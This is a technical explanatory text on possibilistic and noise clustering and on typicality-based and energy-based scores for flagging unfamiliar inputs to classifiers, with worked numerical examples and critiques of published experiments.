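A system can tell 2 from −2 by using the typicalities for all the clusters. With equal widths, dividing each t/(1 − t) by the sum of these values over the clusters gives the fuzzy c-means memberships. Typicalities cannot be calculated from memberships, because the inputs at 1 and −2 have the same memberships but different typicalities. Typicalities therefore contain the relative information in memberships as well as absolute information that memberships lack.

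Some algorithms output both memberships and typicalities, but their typicalities may not have the same meaning. *A Possibilistic Fuzzy c-Means Clustering Algorithm* (Pal, 2005) describes a 1997 model in which each cluster's typicalities must sum to one over all the data points. With 1,000 points, the average typicality for any cluster is then 0.001, so a fixed threshold would mean something different for every size of data set.

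### The "none of the classes" reading

Krishnapuram and Keller interpret typicality as a degree of possibility, or how compatible a point is with a class's prototype. In possibility theory, the possibility that at least one of several statements is true equals the largest of their individual possibilities. The possibility that the input at −20 belongs to either cluster is therefore 0.0025. If the list of classes is complete, at least one should be fully possible, so a largest typicality well below one is evidence that the input fits none of them.

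In *Soft Transition from Probabilistic to Possibilistic Fuzzy Clustering*, Masulli and Rovetta (2005) compare ordinary memberships, which sum to one, to the probabilities of mutually exclusive events, exactly one of which must happen. They treat typicalities like the probabilities of independent events, all or none of which may happen. An input can therefore have typicalities of 0.9 and 0.8 for two classes.

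Possibilistic clustering requires each point to have a typicality above zero for at least one cluster. The formula gives a positive value at any finite distance, so 0.0001 meets this condition as well as 0.9 does. A point can therefore meet it and still be read as belonging to none of the clusters, although *A Novel Adaptive Possibilistic Clustering Algorithm* (Xenaki, Koutroumbas and Rontogiannis, 2016) loosely paraphrases the condition as each point belonging to at least one cluster.

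High typicality is weaker evidence than low typicality. It means the input's position gives no reason to exclude a class, but an input from an unlisted class may also lie close to that class's prototype. A rare skin lesion that a network represents almost exactly like a common mole, for example, would have a high typicality for "mole".

The typicality below which an input should count as unfamiliar depends on the spread of the familiar inputs. Suppose the inputs of one class follow a normal distribution with variance 1 around the prototype at 0, with η = 1 and m = 2. An input one standard deviation away scores 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly flag almost a third of the class. About 4.6% of the class lies more than two standard deviations away and scores below 0.2, and about 0.3% scores below 0.1. These shares hold only in one dimension, and typicalities behave differently when feature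 vectors have hundreds of dimensions.

### The fuzzifier and the exponential form

The fuzzifier m sets how sharply typicality falls around the distance where it equals one half. With η = 1, a point at −2 has a typicality for the cluster at 0 of 0.33 when m = 3, 0.2 when m = 2, 0.06 when m = 1.5 and about one millionth when m = 1.1. As m approaches 1, typicality approaches 1 for every point with d² below η and 0 for every point beyond it.

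In 1996, Krishnapuram and Keller proposed a version without a fuzzifier, which Xenaki and colleagues and many others use. It replaces the penalty, so that each point and cluster contribute

t × d² + η × (t ln t − t).

The new penalty is 0 at t = 0 and falls to −η at t = 1, so it also rewards high typicality. Setting the derivative, d² + η ln t, to zero gives

t = exp(−d²/η).

With η = 1, this gives a typicality of 0.37 at 1, 0.018 at −2 and about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ at −20. The width parameter η has a slightly different meaning here, because typicality at d² = η is 0.37 instead of 0.5.

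The exponential form is closely related to the Gaussian mixture. With η = 2, the typicality exp(−d²/2) is the bell curve of a cluster with variance 1, rescaled to a height of 1. If the clusters have equal weights and variances, dividing each of the two typicalities by their sum gives exactly the mixture's posterior probabilities. Masulli and Rovetta make the same comparison with maximum-entropy clustering, a related method whose memberships sum to one. If all the clusters have the same width, the two methods' formulas differ only in this division.

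Both the original and the exponential typicality fall steadily as d²/η rises. If every cluster uses the same formula and the same m, the cluster with the smallest d²/η always has the largest typicality, and inputs rank in the same order whichever formula and m are chosen. Once the prototypes and widths are fixed, the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore the same for m = 1.1, m = 3 and the exponential form. The choice does affect the numerical threshold and where the prototypes end up, the latter because typicalities serve as weights during clustering.

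### Running the algorithm

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Run fuzzy c-means to get initial prototypes and memberships.
2. Estimate each cluster's width parameter as η_k = K × Σ u_k^m d_k² / Σ u_k^m, where the sums cover all points and K is usually 1.
3. Compute the typicality of every point for every cluster.
4. Move each prototype to the average of all points, weighted by t_k^m (or by t_k in the exponential form).
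5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the prototypes stop moving.

The formula in step 2 is an average squared distance from the prototype, in which points with higher membership count more. Keller and Krishnapuram found that this formula worked best in practice. They allow η_k to be re-estimated in every round but warn that this can make the algorithm unstable.

The earlier example had ten points at 0, ten at 4 and a stray point at −20. With m = 2 and both widths fixed at 1, one possibilistic update from prototypes at 0 and 4 moves them to 0.014 and 3.986, compared with −0.67 and 3.60 in fuzzy c-means. The stray point has almost no influence, and each prototype's small remaining shift comes from the points in the other group.

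Estimating the widths from the data gives a much worse result in this example. Fuzzy c-means ends with prototypes at −0.76 and 3.61 and gives the stray point a membership of 0.60 in the first cluster. The point's large squared distance then dominates the averages in step 2, and the resulting widths are about 14.6 and 9.0. With these widths, possibilistic c-means moves the prototypes to 1.99 and 3.19, and the first lies in the gap between the groups.

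In 1993, Krishnapuram and Keller also suggested estimating each width by averaging the squared distance only over points whose membership exceeds a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.7 would exclude the stray point and give widths of 0.57 and 0.15. With these widths, the prototypes would return almost exactly to 0 and 4.

The choice of η can affect the final clusters, as the example shows, although Keller and Krishnapuram report that tenfold changes had little effect in their experiments. Xenaki and colleagues describe poorly chosen widths as a major weakness, and warn that the algorithm may miss a sparse cluster beside a dense one or even treat the entire data set as a single cluster.

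Where the widths suit the data, the method can be very robust. Prototypes may be curves instead of points, with d measuring a point's distance from the curve. In the noisy synthetic image where fuzzy clustering found a distorted circle, possibilistic clustering found a circle that the noise barely changed. The same approach found eight curves and lines in the blurred, broken outline of a model Space Shuttle. Each demonstration used a single image and tested whether outliers distort the prototypes. Neither tested whether typicality can flag a new input as unfamiliar.

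### Coincident clusters

*Comments on "A possibilistic approach to clustering"* (Barni, Cappellini and Mecocci, 1996) reported that the algorithm tends to place several prototypes in the same position, so a user who asks for three clusters may get the same cluster three times.

The cause is the same independence that makes typicality useful. Ferraro and Giordani point out that the objective is a sum of separate parts, one per cluster, so the algorithm solves a separate minimisation problem for each cluster. If the widths are equal, these problems are identical except for their starting positions. In fuzzy c-means, the sum-to-one rule prevents this, because a point that belongs mostly to one cluster has little membership left for another.

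Coincident clusters can even be a better solution than separate ones under the objective, which the algorithm minimises. Suppose twelve points lie at 0 and eight at 4, with η = 1 and m = 2. A prototype at 0 adds about 7.5 to the objective, all from the eight points at 4, and a prototype at 4 adds about 11.3, all from the twelve points at 0. Putting one prototype on each group therefore gives a total of 18.8, while putting both at 0 gives only 15.1. The algorithm finds both groups only if a prototype starts near each one and the algorithm stops at a local minimum, where no small move lowers the objective.

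Wide clusters can remove these local minima. With two equal groups at 0 and 4, each group has its own minimum while η is below 12. Above 12, the only minimum is at the midpoint, 2, and every prototype ends up there. This is why a prototype moved into the empty gap in the earlier example, where the width was 14.6.

Krishnapuram and Keller (1996) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The possibilistic C-means algorithm*, which examines the principles behind the method and reinterprets the results on Barni and colleagues' data sets. According to Ferraro and Giordani, Krishnapuram and Keller suggested starting from the fuzzy c-means solution, which usually puts the prototypes in different groups. Part of the reply discusses starting with more prototypes than needed. Possibilistic c-means is a mode-seeking method, so each prototype moves towards a nearby dense region. If two prototypes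 meet, they have reached the same region, and the user can delete one.

Starting possibilistic clustering from fuzzy c-means does not always work. Xenaki and colleagues tested the exponential form on 17 points in two groups, one of twelve and the other of five. Fuzzy c-means placed one prototype in each group, but the possibilistic algorithm then moved the smaller group's prototype into the larger group. One point in the larger group had a typicality of 0.09 for the second cluster after the first round and 0.71 after the thirteenth. The smaller cluster's estimated width was too large because the many points in the larger group contributed to it, even with small memberships. Their adaptive version updates each cluster's width using only the points that are more typical of that cluster than of any other, and it kept the two prototypes apart on these data.

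Other remedies change the objective. Ferraro and Giordani, for example, use a repulsion term that grows without limit as two prototypes approach each other. It affects only the prototype update, so the typicality formula stays the same. *On the Convergence of the Sparse Possibilistic C-Means Algorithm* (Koutroumbas, Xenaki and Rontogiannis, 2018) shows that the 1996 algorithm converges to a local minimum of its objective, but prototypes can coincide at such a minimum, so guaranteeing convergence would not solve the problem.

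### Typicality with labelled classes

Most of this objection no longer applies when each class has labelled data and its own prototype. A classifier can use the average feature vector of each class as its prototype, and the average squared distance of the class's training points from that prototype as η. The labels replace the memberships from fuzzy c-means, with 1 for a point's own class and 0 for the others. The prototypes then stay fixed, so they cannot drift together, and the system only has to apply the typicality formula to each new input.

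Two class prototypes may still lie close together if the network gives both classes similar feature vectors. This makes inputs from the two classes ambiguous, but an input far from both prototypes can still have low typicality for both classes.

Running possibilistic clustering on one class at a time can also improve a labelled prototype. Suppose a class has ten training points at 0 and one mislabelled point at −20, so their average is −1.82. With η = 1 and m = 2, a single possibilistic update moves the prototype from this average to about −0.0003. Each run uses one prototype and only that class's data, so the prototype has no other cluster to merge with. The width again has to come from a method that the bad point does not dominate.

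Prototypes can coincide again when a class needs several of them. Melanomas, for example, vary greatly in appearance, so a system might look for two clusters within the class. If both prototypes move to the larger group, the smaller group has none. With groups at 0 and 4 and η = 1, members of the smaller group would have a typicality of about 0.06, and the system would probably defer them even though they were in the training data. Only the missing prototype harms detection, because two identical prototypes give the same largest typicality as one. Checking that most training inputs score above the threshold would reveal the gap.

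### From clusters to a classifier

Clusters found without labels have no class names, so a classifier also needs a way to link clusters to classes. The simplest way is to give each cluster the most common label among its points. A possibilistic classifier then finds the cluster for which the input has the highest typicality and outputs that cluster's label, or defers if the typicality is below a threshold.

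*Fuzzy Relational Classifier Trained by Fuzzy Clustering* (Setnes and Babuška, 1999) links clusters to classes more flexibly, so a class can cover several clusters and a cluster can serve several classes. The classifier first runs fuzzy c-means without the labels, then computes a link strength r between 0 and 1 for every pair of cluster and class. For each training point with membership u in the cluster and degree y in the class (usually 0 or 1), it calculates min(1, 1 − u + y). The strength r is the smallest of these values, so a single point with high membership in the cluster but a different label makes the link weak.

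For a new input, the degree for each class is the largest value of u + r − 1 over the clusters, or zero if all of them are negative. The classifier chooses the class with the highest degree and rejects the input if two classes tie. Setnes and Babuška interpret low degrees for all classes as a conflict in the training data, and high degrees for all classes as too little evidence, because no training point rules out any class.

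These memberships come from fuzzy c-means and sum to one, so the classifier does not use typicality. If the clusters at 0 and 4 correspond perfectly to classes A and B, the unfamiliar input at −20 gets degrees of 0.59 for A and 0.41 for B, and the classifier assigns it to A. No class degree can exceed the largest membership, and that membership approaches one divided by the number of clusters far from the data. With many clusters, a very distant input therefore gets low degrees for all classes, which the scheme treats as conflict, although the problem is a lack of evidence.

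Replacing the memberships with typicalities would reduce the degrees at −20 to 0.0025 and 0.0017. A threshold could then flag the input as unfamiliar, but conflicting labels could also produce low degrees. Checking the typicalities before applying the links would distinguish the two causes.

Setnes and Babuška tested whether their classifier could identify four cows from recordings of their calls. In 50 random splits of 68 recordings into training and test halves, it did better overall than a classifier that uses the nearest labelled cluster centre. On 31 further recordings, it did better than both that classifier and a neuro-fuzzy one. The experiment supports the flexible link between clusters and classes, but it does not test whether the classifier would reject an animal outside the training set.

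### Typicality in streaming data

A recent clustering method applies typicality to data that arrive continuously, such as network traffic. Dale, Keller and Galusha (2026), in *Single-pass Possibilistic Clustering with Damped Window Footprints*, process each point once and then discard it. They replace the ordinary distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a centre relative to the cluster's spread in that direction. With centre μ and covariance matrix Σ, typicality becomes

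t = 1 / (1 + [(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]^(1/(m−1))).

The covariance matrix Σ replaces η and allows elongated clusters. With m = 2, if a cluster has a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along the other, a point 3 units from the centre has a typicality of 0.5 along the long axis and 0.1 along the short one. If Σ is η times the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the original one.

The algorithm summarises the stream with a fixed number of structures, 30 or 50 in the experiments. Each structure has a centre, a covariance matrix and a weight that reflects how typical recent points have been of it. Every new point starts as its own structure. When there are too many structures, the algorithm deletes those with very low weight, or merges them into their best match if the typicality between them is at least about 0.05. If all the weights are high enough, it merges the two most similar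 structures. Older points can count for less, so the summary follows changes in the stream. The standard algorithm DBSCAN then groups the structures into the final clusters, using a distance based on how typical they are of each other.

Dale and colleagues compared the method with five other streaming algorithms on four data sets. They measured purity, the share of points whose label matches the commonest one in their cluster, and normalised mutual information, which measures how closely the clusters correspond to the true groups:

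| Data | Result for the possibilistic method |
|---|---|
| Seven clusters in two dimensions, some touching | Near-perfect on both measures |
| Three moving sine waves | Perfect, as were two other algorithms |
| Three overlapping, elongated clusters | Best of the six, but all scored lower, and it split one cluster into three |
| 16 well-separated clusters in 1,024 dimensions | Good, as were two other algorithms |

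The last result needs some caution because each covariance matrix had over a million entries, while the stream contained only 1,024 points. Dale and colleagues attribute the success to the compact, well-separated clusters and recommend first reducing the number of dimensions in such data.

They also argue that the fuzzifier gives typicality an advantage over a Gaussian model. In their example of two nearly touching circles of points, typicality with m = 1.1 covers one circle without giving high values to the other. But for a single structure with a fixed centre and covariance, Gaussian density and typicality both fall with Mahalanobis distance, so suitable thresholds on each select the same region. The fuzzifier changes how steeply typicality falls, which matters for merging structures but doesn't affect which of two inputs ranks as more familiar.

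The experiments measure how well the method finds clusters and do not test whether it can reject unfamiliar inputs. However, Dale and colleagues report that, far from all the data, typicality was extremely low for every structure and highest for the one with the largest covariance rather than the one with the nearest centre. For example, with m = 2, clusters with centres at 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 give typicalities of 0.0025 and 0.0069 at −20. The wider cluster scores higher, as it did in the Gaussian mixture, where its posterior probability was almost exactly 1.

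## Noise clusters and partly normalised memberships

Possibilistic clustering removes all competition between clusters. This allows an outlier to have low typicality for every cluster, but it also allows prototypes to coincide. Other methods keep some of the competition. Noise clustering adds an extra cluster for outliers, and possibilistic fuzzy c-means calculates both memberships and typicalities. Graded possibilistic clustering has a setting that gradually relaxes the rule that memberships must sum to one, until the rule no longer applies.

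### A cluster at a constant distance

Rajesh Davé proposed noise clustering in 1991, two years before possibilistic c-means appeared. The method adds one cluster that has no prototype and, by definition, lies at the same distance δ from every point. If u_* is a point's membership in this noise cluster, the point contributes

Σ_k u_k^m × d_k² + u_*^m × δ²

to the total that the algorithm minimises. The memberships must still sum to one, but the sum now includes u_*. The fuzzy c-means formula therefore applies with δ as one more distance. With m = 2, it gives

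u_k = (1/d_k²) / (Σ_j 1/d_j² + 1/δ²) and u_* = (1/δ²) / (Σ_j 1/d_j² + 1/δ²).

For other values of m, each squared distance is raised to the power 1/(m−1). With prototypes at 0 and 4, δ = 1 and m = 2, the memberships are:

| Input | Cluster at 0 | Cluster at 4 | Noise cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| −20 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

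The noise cluster has the largest membership exactly when every prototype is farther away than δ. A system that picks the cluster with the largest membership, and defers if that is the noise cluster, is therefore a nearest-prototype classifier with a cut-off distance of δ. It would make the same decisions if it instead deferred when the largest typicality is below one half, with η = δ² for every cluster.

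### Membership as a product

A point's membership in a real cluster is its fuzzy c-means membership multiplied by a weight that is the same for all the real clusters. To see this, define D² as 1 / Σ_j (1/d_j²), which is the harmonic mean of the squared distances divided by the number of clusters. With m = 2, the weight is

w = 1 − u_* = 1 / (1 + D²/δ²).

This is the typicality formula with D² in place of d² and δ² in place of η. At −2, D² is 3.6, so w is 0.22. Multiplying w by the fuzzy c-means membership in the cluster at 0, which is 0.90, gives the 0.20 in the table. The fuzzy c-means memberships divide the point among the clusters, and w falls towards zero as the point moves away from all of them.

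*Noise clustering algorithm revisited* (1997) derived this factorisation and pointed out the role of the harmonic mean. Davé and Sen (1998), in *Generalized noise clustering as a robust fuzzy c-M-estimators model*, related the weight to M-estimators, statistical methods that reduce the influence of outliers on an average. They showed that the weights of several standard M-estimators can replace this weight.

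With one real cluster, the fuzzy c-means membership is always 1 and D² equals d², so noise clustering reduces to possibilistic c-means with η = δ². The objectives also match, because the noise membership u_* is 1 − u and each point contributes u^m × d² + (1 − u)^m × δ². Possibilistic c-means with several clusters is a sum of such terms, so one can interpret it as having a separate noise cluster for each real one, as *PCM and APCM Revisited* (2016) notes.

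The real clusters still compete with each other because they share a single noise cluster. In the earlier example with twelve points at 0 and eight at 4, the possibilistic objective was lower when the prototypes coincided. With δ = 1 and m = 2, the noise clustering objective is lower for the correct solution. It is zero with one prototype on each group and 7.1 with both at 0.

The shared weight also changes how inputs rank. The inputs at 2 and −2 have the same largest typicality, but their noise memberships are 0.67 and 0.78, because the input at 2 is near two prototypes and the input at −2 is near only one. Noise clustering therefore treats inputs between the classes as somewhat more familiar. This helps if such inputs are mostly ambiguous members of the known classes, but hurts if unfamiliar inputs often fall between the classes.

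The same effect grows with the number of classes. With δ = 1, an input at distance 10 from a single prototype has a noise membership of 0.99. If there are 100 prototypes, all at distance 10, the noise membership is only 0.50. A threshold on noise membership that works for ten classes may therefore miss unfamiliar inputs when there are a thousand. Comparing the noise membership with the largest real membership avoids this problem, since each real membership is only 0.005 in the example with 100 prototypes.

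### Choosing the noise distance

If δ is too small, the noise cluster takes in ordinary points, and if it is too large, the method behaves like fuzzy c-means. Davé's rule sets δ² to a multiplier λ times the average squared distance between all points and all prototypes.

In the example with ten points at 0, ten at 4 and a stray point at −20, prototypes at 0 and 4 give an average squared distance of 30.9, so δ is about 5.6 when λ = 1. The stray point contributes three quarters of the total, which raises the threshold meant to exclude it. Its noise membership is still 0.88, and one update moves the prototypes only to −0.01 and 3.99, a far smaller shift than in fuzzy c-means.

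A common way to choose λ is to lower it step by step and watch the share of points that the noise cluster absorbs. Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Robust fuzzy clustering for high-dimensional multivariate time series with outlier detection*, which clusters recordings such as brain signals. Each cluster's prototype is a subspace instead of a point, and a recording's distance from the cluster is the error in reconstructing it from that subspace. In their example, the share of recordings counted as outliers rose from zero at λ = 1 to about 20% near λ = 0.016, stayed there as λ fell further, and jumped to nearly 100% at about 0.0004. They chose 0.0009, just before the jump. Since δ is proportional to the square root of λ, it could vary about fourfold along this plateau without much effect. The plateau exists because the outliers are clearly separate from the other recordings.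 If there is no clear gap between unfamiliar and familiar inputs, the curve may not show where to stop.

*A Novel Approach to Noise Clustering for Outlier Detection*, by Rehm, Klawonn and Kruse, identifies another weakness in Davé's rule. Adding prototypes brings each point closer to its nearest prototype but barely changes its average distance to all of them. The noise distance therefore becomes too large relative to the size of the clusters, and the method misses outliers.

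They proposed basing δ on volume instead. Their method estimates the volume V of the region that the data occupy, divides it equally among the K real prototypes, and finds the radius r of a ball with volume V/K. The noise distance δ is 1.5r, a factor that worked well in their tests. A box around all the data gives a rough estimate of V, which can be poor when there are outliers. Dividing the space into smaller boxes gives a closer estimate. In the example, the data run from −20 to 4, so each of the two prototypes gets a length of 12, r is 6 and δ is 9, which is larger than the value from Davé's rule.

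Rehm and colleagues also needed a rule for calling a point an outlier, because typical noise memberships depend on the number of prototypes. They flag a point if its noise membership exceeds the average over the data by more than a chosen number of standard deviations, 1.4 in their test. The test used 45 artificial points in two dimensions, in two clusters with some noise around them. With two prototypes, the volume rule flagged two more points than Davé's rule. With four, Davé's rule flagged none, while the volume rule gave the same result as before. This supports their explanation of the weakness, but they judged the results by eye on a single data set.

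The volume rule loses its main advantage in the feature space of a neural network. The radius is proportional to (V/K)^(1/p), where p is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, going from two prototypes to four reduces δ by 29%, but in 512 dimensions it reduces δ by only about 0.1%.

Both rules produce one δ for all the clusters, which suits only clusters of similar width. If two well-separated one-dimensional classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a cut-off distance of 2 rejects about 5% of the first class and half of the second. *A unified approach for cluster-wise and general noise rejection approaches* describes the alternative of giving each cluster its own cut-off in hard clustering. A point can then belong to several clusters or to none, as in possibilistic clustering.

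### Sorting new cases into known types

Ecologists have used noise clustering to assign new cases to existing types and set aside those that fit none, a task close to the one a deployed classifier faces. *New article* (2010), by the Biodiversity and Landscape Ecology Lab, summarises a comparison in which fuzzy c-means failed to indicate when a vegetation plot belonged to none of the existing types.

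Wiser and De Cáceres (2013), in *Updating vegetation classifications*, started from 24 types of New Zealand forest and shrubland that earlier work had defined from 1,177 plots. They dropped seven poorly supported types and kept the prototypes of the other 17 fixed. They then calculated memberships for the original plots and for a sample drawn from 12,374 further records. A plot counted as assigned if its membership in one type was at least 0.5, as unassigned if its noise membership was at least 0.5, and as transitional otherwise.

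This rule separates ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones if δ is large enough. With prototypes at 0 and 4, m = 2 and δ = 3, the input at 2 has a membership of 0.41 in each cluster and is transitional. The input at −2 belongs to the cluster at 0 with a membership of 0.64, and the input at −20 has a noise membership of 0.96 and is unassigned. But with δ = 1, the input at 2 would also be unassigned.

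Wiser and De Cáceres set δ to 0.83, on a scale where two plots with no species in common are 1.41 apart. Their fuzzifier of 1.1 makes the cut-off sharp. A plot 5% farther than δ from its nearest type, and much farther from the rest, has a noise membership of 0.73.

They defined 12 new types from the unassigned plots, including rare types that ecologists already knew but the original survey had sampled too sparsely to define. The unassigned plots therefore contained coherent vegetation types missing from the old classification, as well as erratic cases. They did not measure how many plots the method wrongly left unassigned, which would have required an independent judgement of each plot.

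### Memberships and typicalities together

Possibilistic fuzzy c-means, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2005, gives each point a membership and a typicality for every cluster. Cebeci, Kavlak and Yildiz, in *Possibilistic Fuzzy C-Means Clustering Algorithm* (2024), the documentation for a software implementation, set out its formulas. If the memberships and typicalities have the same exponent m, each point contributes

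Σ_k [ (a × u_k^m + b × t_k^m) × d_k² + η_k × (1 − t_k)^m ]

to the objective, where a and b set the relative importance of the two parts.

When the prototypes are fixed, the memberships and typicalities do not affect each other. The memberships follow the ordinary fuzzy c-means formula, and the typicalities follow the possibilistic formula with η_k/b as the width parameter. They interact only when the prototypes are updated, because each prototype is an average of the points weighted by a × u_k^m + b × t_k^m. The membership term discourages prototypes from coinciding, and the typicality term gives more weight to points near the prototype.

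The membership part of the method still lets outliers pull on the prototypes, although Pal and colleagues state that the method solves the noise sensitivity of fuzzy c-means. In the example with the stray point at −20, one update with a = b = η = 1 and m = 2 moves the prototypes from 0 and 4 to −0.34 and 3.79, about half the shift in fuzzy c-means. Increasing b to 10 reduces the shift of the first prototype to −0.06 but also reduces the effective width from 1 to 0.1, so typicality falls much faster with distance.

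The typicalities are the useful output for detecting unfamiliar inputs, while the memberships show which classes an ambiguous input lies between. *Possibilistic Fuzzy Local Information C-Means for Sonar Image Segmentation* (2017) similarly uses memberships to divide a sonar image into regions of sea floor and typicalities to identify pixels that fit no region, such as noise or an object on the bottom.

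### Graded possibility

Masulli and Rovetta start from the exponential typicality t_k = exp(−d_k²/η) and divide it by a number Z, which depends on a setting α between 0 and 1. Rovetta and Masulli, in *Spectral indexes of quality, diversity and stability in fuzzy clustering*, give the version intended for rejecting outliers. The membership is u_k = t_k / Z, where

- Z = Σ_j t_j if that sum is greater than 1,
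- Z = (Σ_j t_j^α)^(1/α) if Σ_j t_j^α is less than 1,
- Z = 1 otherwise.

With α = 1, the memberships always sum to one. As α approaches 0, the second case applies only at increasingly large distances, and low typicalities elsewhere are unchanged. Clusters still compete for a point that is highly typical of several, because the memberships cannot sum to more than one. An earlier, symmetric version also relaxes this upper limit.

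For example, when η = 4, the input at −2 has a typicality of 0.37 for the cluster at 0. Its membership in that cluster is 0.9997 with α = 1, 0.96 with α = 0.5 and 0.37 with α = 0.1.

In Masulli and Rovetta's demonstration with two clusters, an outlier's largest membership fell from almost 1 to about 0.07 as α decreased from 1 to 0. A harder test had 600 points, of which 10% formed three clusters and the rest were spread widely around them. The outlier-rejecting version placed its prototypes close to the true centres in all ten runs. With the same settings, the sum-to-one rule put all the prototypes at the overall average in every run. With a different starting width, it did better in six of ten runs, but its prototypes were still clearly farther from the true centres than those of the outlier-rejecting version.

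However, the formula can make very distant inputs appear familiar. For any α above 0, a sufficiently distant input meets the condition for the second case, which raises its memberships until the values of u_k^α sum to one. With α = 0.1 and η = 4, membership in the cluster at 0 falls to about 0.06 near −3.4, then rises to 0.89 at −20. The input at −20 therefore appears more familiar than the one at −2. A smaller α moves the turning point farther out, but only the limiting case α = 0 removes it. A system that uses graded memberships to flag unfamiliar inputs should therefore use that case or check the typicalities before dividing by Z.

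### Outlier tests on small data sets

In *Two novel outlier detection approaches based on unsupervised possibilistic and fuzzy clustering*, Cebeci (2022) tested whether typicalities can identify outliers. The typicalities came from a 2010 algorithm that combines typicalities with memberships, as possibilistic fuzzy c-means does. Cebeci compared a rule that flags a point if its average typicality over all clusters is at or below a threshold with one that flags it if its typicality for every cluster is below a threshold. Cebeci recommended thresholds of 0.01 for the average rule on large data sets and 0.05 for the every-cluster rule.

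The first artificial data set had four clusters of 30 points in three dimensions, plus ten outliers. The results depended on how many clusters the user requested:

| Clusters requested | Average rule: outliers found | Average rule: false alarms | Every-cluster rule: outliers found | Every-cluster rule: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
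| 5 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

With five or six clusters, two neighbouring outliers got a cluster of their own, so their typicality was high. Cebeci detects them with an extra rule that treats very small clusters as outliers.

Three existing methods were run on the same data. HDoutliers, which looks for unusually large gaps between points, found exactly the ten outliers. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, found eight of the ten and wrongly flagged two other points. The mvoutlier package, based on a robust Mahalanobis distance, flagged 45 points, including all ten outliers. The average rule with four clusters equalled HDoutliers, the best of the three.

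The second artificial data set was the 45 points from Rehm and colleagues. For the correct answer, Cebeci used the seven points that their method had flagged, so this test measured agreement with another algorithm. With two clusters, the best number by all the standard quality measures, the average rule found four of the seven points and the every-cluster rule found three. The average rule found all seven only with five clusters.

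Cebeci also used five real data sets in which the outliers came from classes that the normal data lacked. In the handwriting data, for instance, the normal points were eights and the outliers were other digits. The table shows how many points each rule flagged:

| Data | Points | Features | True outliers | Average rule, threshold 0.01 | Average rule, threshold 0.05 | Every-cluster rule, threshold 0.05 |
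|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 367 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 16 |
| Letters | 1,600 | 32 | 100 | 40 | 491 | 242 |
| Handwritten digits | 809 | 16 | 90 | 100 | 239 | 206 |
| Satellite images | 5,100 | 36 | 75 | 78 | 372 | 207 |
| Wine | 129 | 13 | 10 | 2 | 16 | 8 |

Cebeci concludes that the average rule with a threshold of 0.01 found all the outliers in the cancer, digit and satellite data. The published results do not establish this, because they give only how many points were flagged, not how many of those were true outliers. The 78 points flagged in the satellite data could include all 75 outliers or very few of them. The paper also gives two figures for the outliers in the cancer data, 10 in a table and 21 in the text, and only the first matches the stated rate of 2.7%. Cebeci did not run the other detection methods on the real data.

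The counts alone show that no single threshold suited every data set. At 0.01, the average rule flagged about as many points as there were outliers in three data sets, but too few in the letter and wine data sets. At 0.05, it flagged almost five times as many letters as there were outliers.

The first artificial data set, where the outliers had known labels, offers some support for using typicality with classifiers. Low typicality can identify isolated points when there are few dimensions and the number of clusters is about right. The real data resemble the problem of an unlisted class, but without a count of correct detections, they cannot show how well typicality solves it. In all these tests, the outliers were present when the algorithm placed its prototypes, whereas a deployed classifier has to compare new inputs with existing prototypes. The tests used at most 36 fixed measurements as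 features, while a typical network has hundreds of learned features. None of them measured whether deferring the flagged points would have reduced a classifier's errors.

The average rule is also a poor choice for classifiers with many classes. With 1,000 well-separated classes, an input exactly at one prototype has a typicality of 1 for that class and almost 0 for the others, so its average is about 0.001. The recommended threshold of 0.01 would therefore flag a perfect example of a known class as an outlier, while the every-cluster rule would accept it.

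## Non-normalised scores from neural classifiers

A neural classifier computes a feature vector and one logit per class before softmax normalises the outputs to sum to one. Detectors can use either the logits, to measure how large the raw outputs are, or the feature vector, usually to measure how far an input lies from the training data. Neither kind of score has to sum to one over the classes, but a logit can keep growing as an input moves away from the training data. Distance scores can avoid this problem and closely resemble typicality, though they have not always detected unfamiliar images better in published tests.

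### What softmax cancels

Let z_max be the largest logit and let L = ln Σ_j exp(z_j), the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula. The largest softmax probability is exp(z_max) divided by that sum, so its logarithm is

ln(largest probability) = z_max − L.

The largest logit, z_max, is the raw score of the preferred class. L combines the logits of all K classes but stays close to the largest, between z_max and z_max + ln K. Adding a constant to every logit shifts z_max and L by the same amount, so the constant cancels in z_max − L. In the earlier examples, L is 12.127 for logits 12 and 10 and −7.873 for logits −8 and −10, but z_max − L is −0.127 in both cases.

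A detector can keep this information by using z_max or L alone. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed L, which they call the negative energy, in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. Their detector needs no retraining and accepts an input if L exceeds a threshold, which they choose so that it accepts a high share of familiar inputs. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network gave a softmax confidence of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to an unfamiliar image of a house number, but L was 11.19 for the familiar image and 7.11 for the house number.

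The largest logit and the energy score L differ by at most ln K, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. Their rankings differ mainly on ambiguous inputs. An ambiguous input with two logits of 5 has a largest logit of 5 and an energy score of 5.69, while a clear input with logits of 5.3 and 0 scores about 5.30 on both. The clear input therefore ranks as more familiar by largest logit but less familiar by energy score. Like the energy score, noise clustering tends to rate ambiguous inputs as more familiar, because its noise membership falls when an input is near several prototypes.

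Liu and colleagues compared the energy score with the largest softmax probability on a network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN (scenes) | 56.03% | 33.68% | 89.83% | 92.62% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 59.48% | 40.14% | 88.20% | 89.89% |
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 88.50% | 85.22% |
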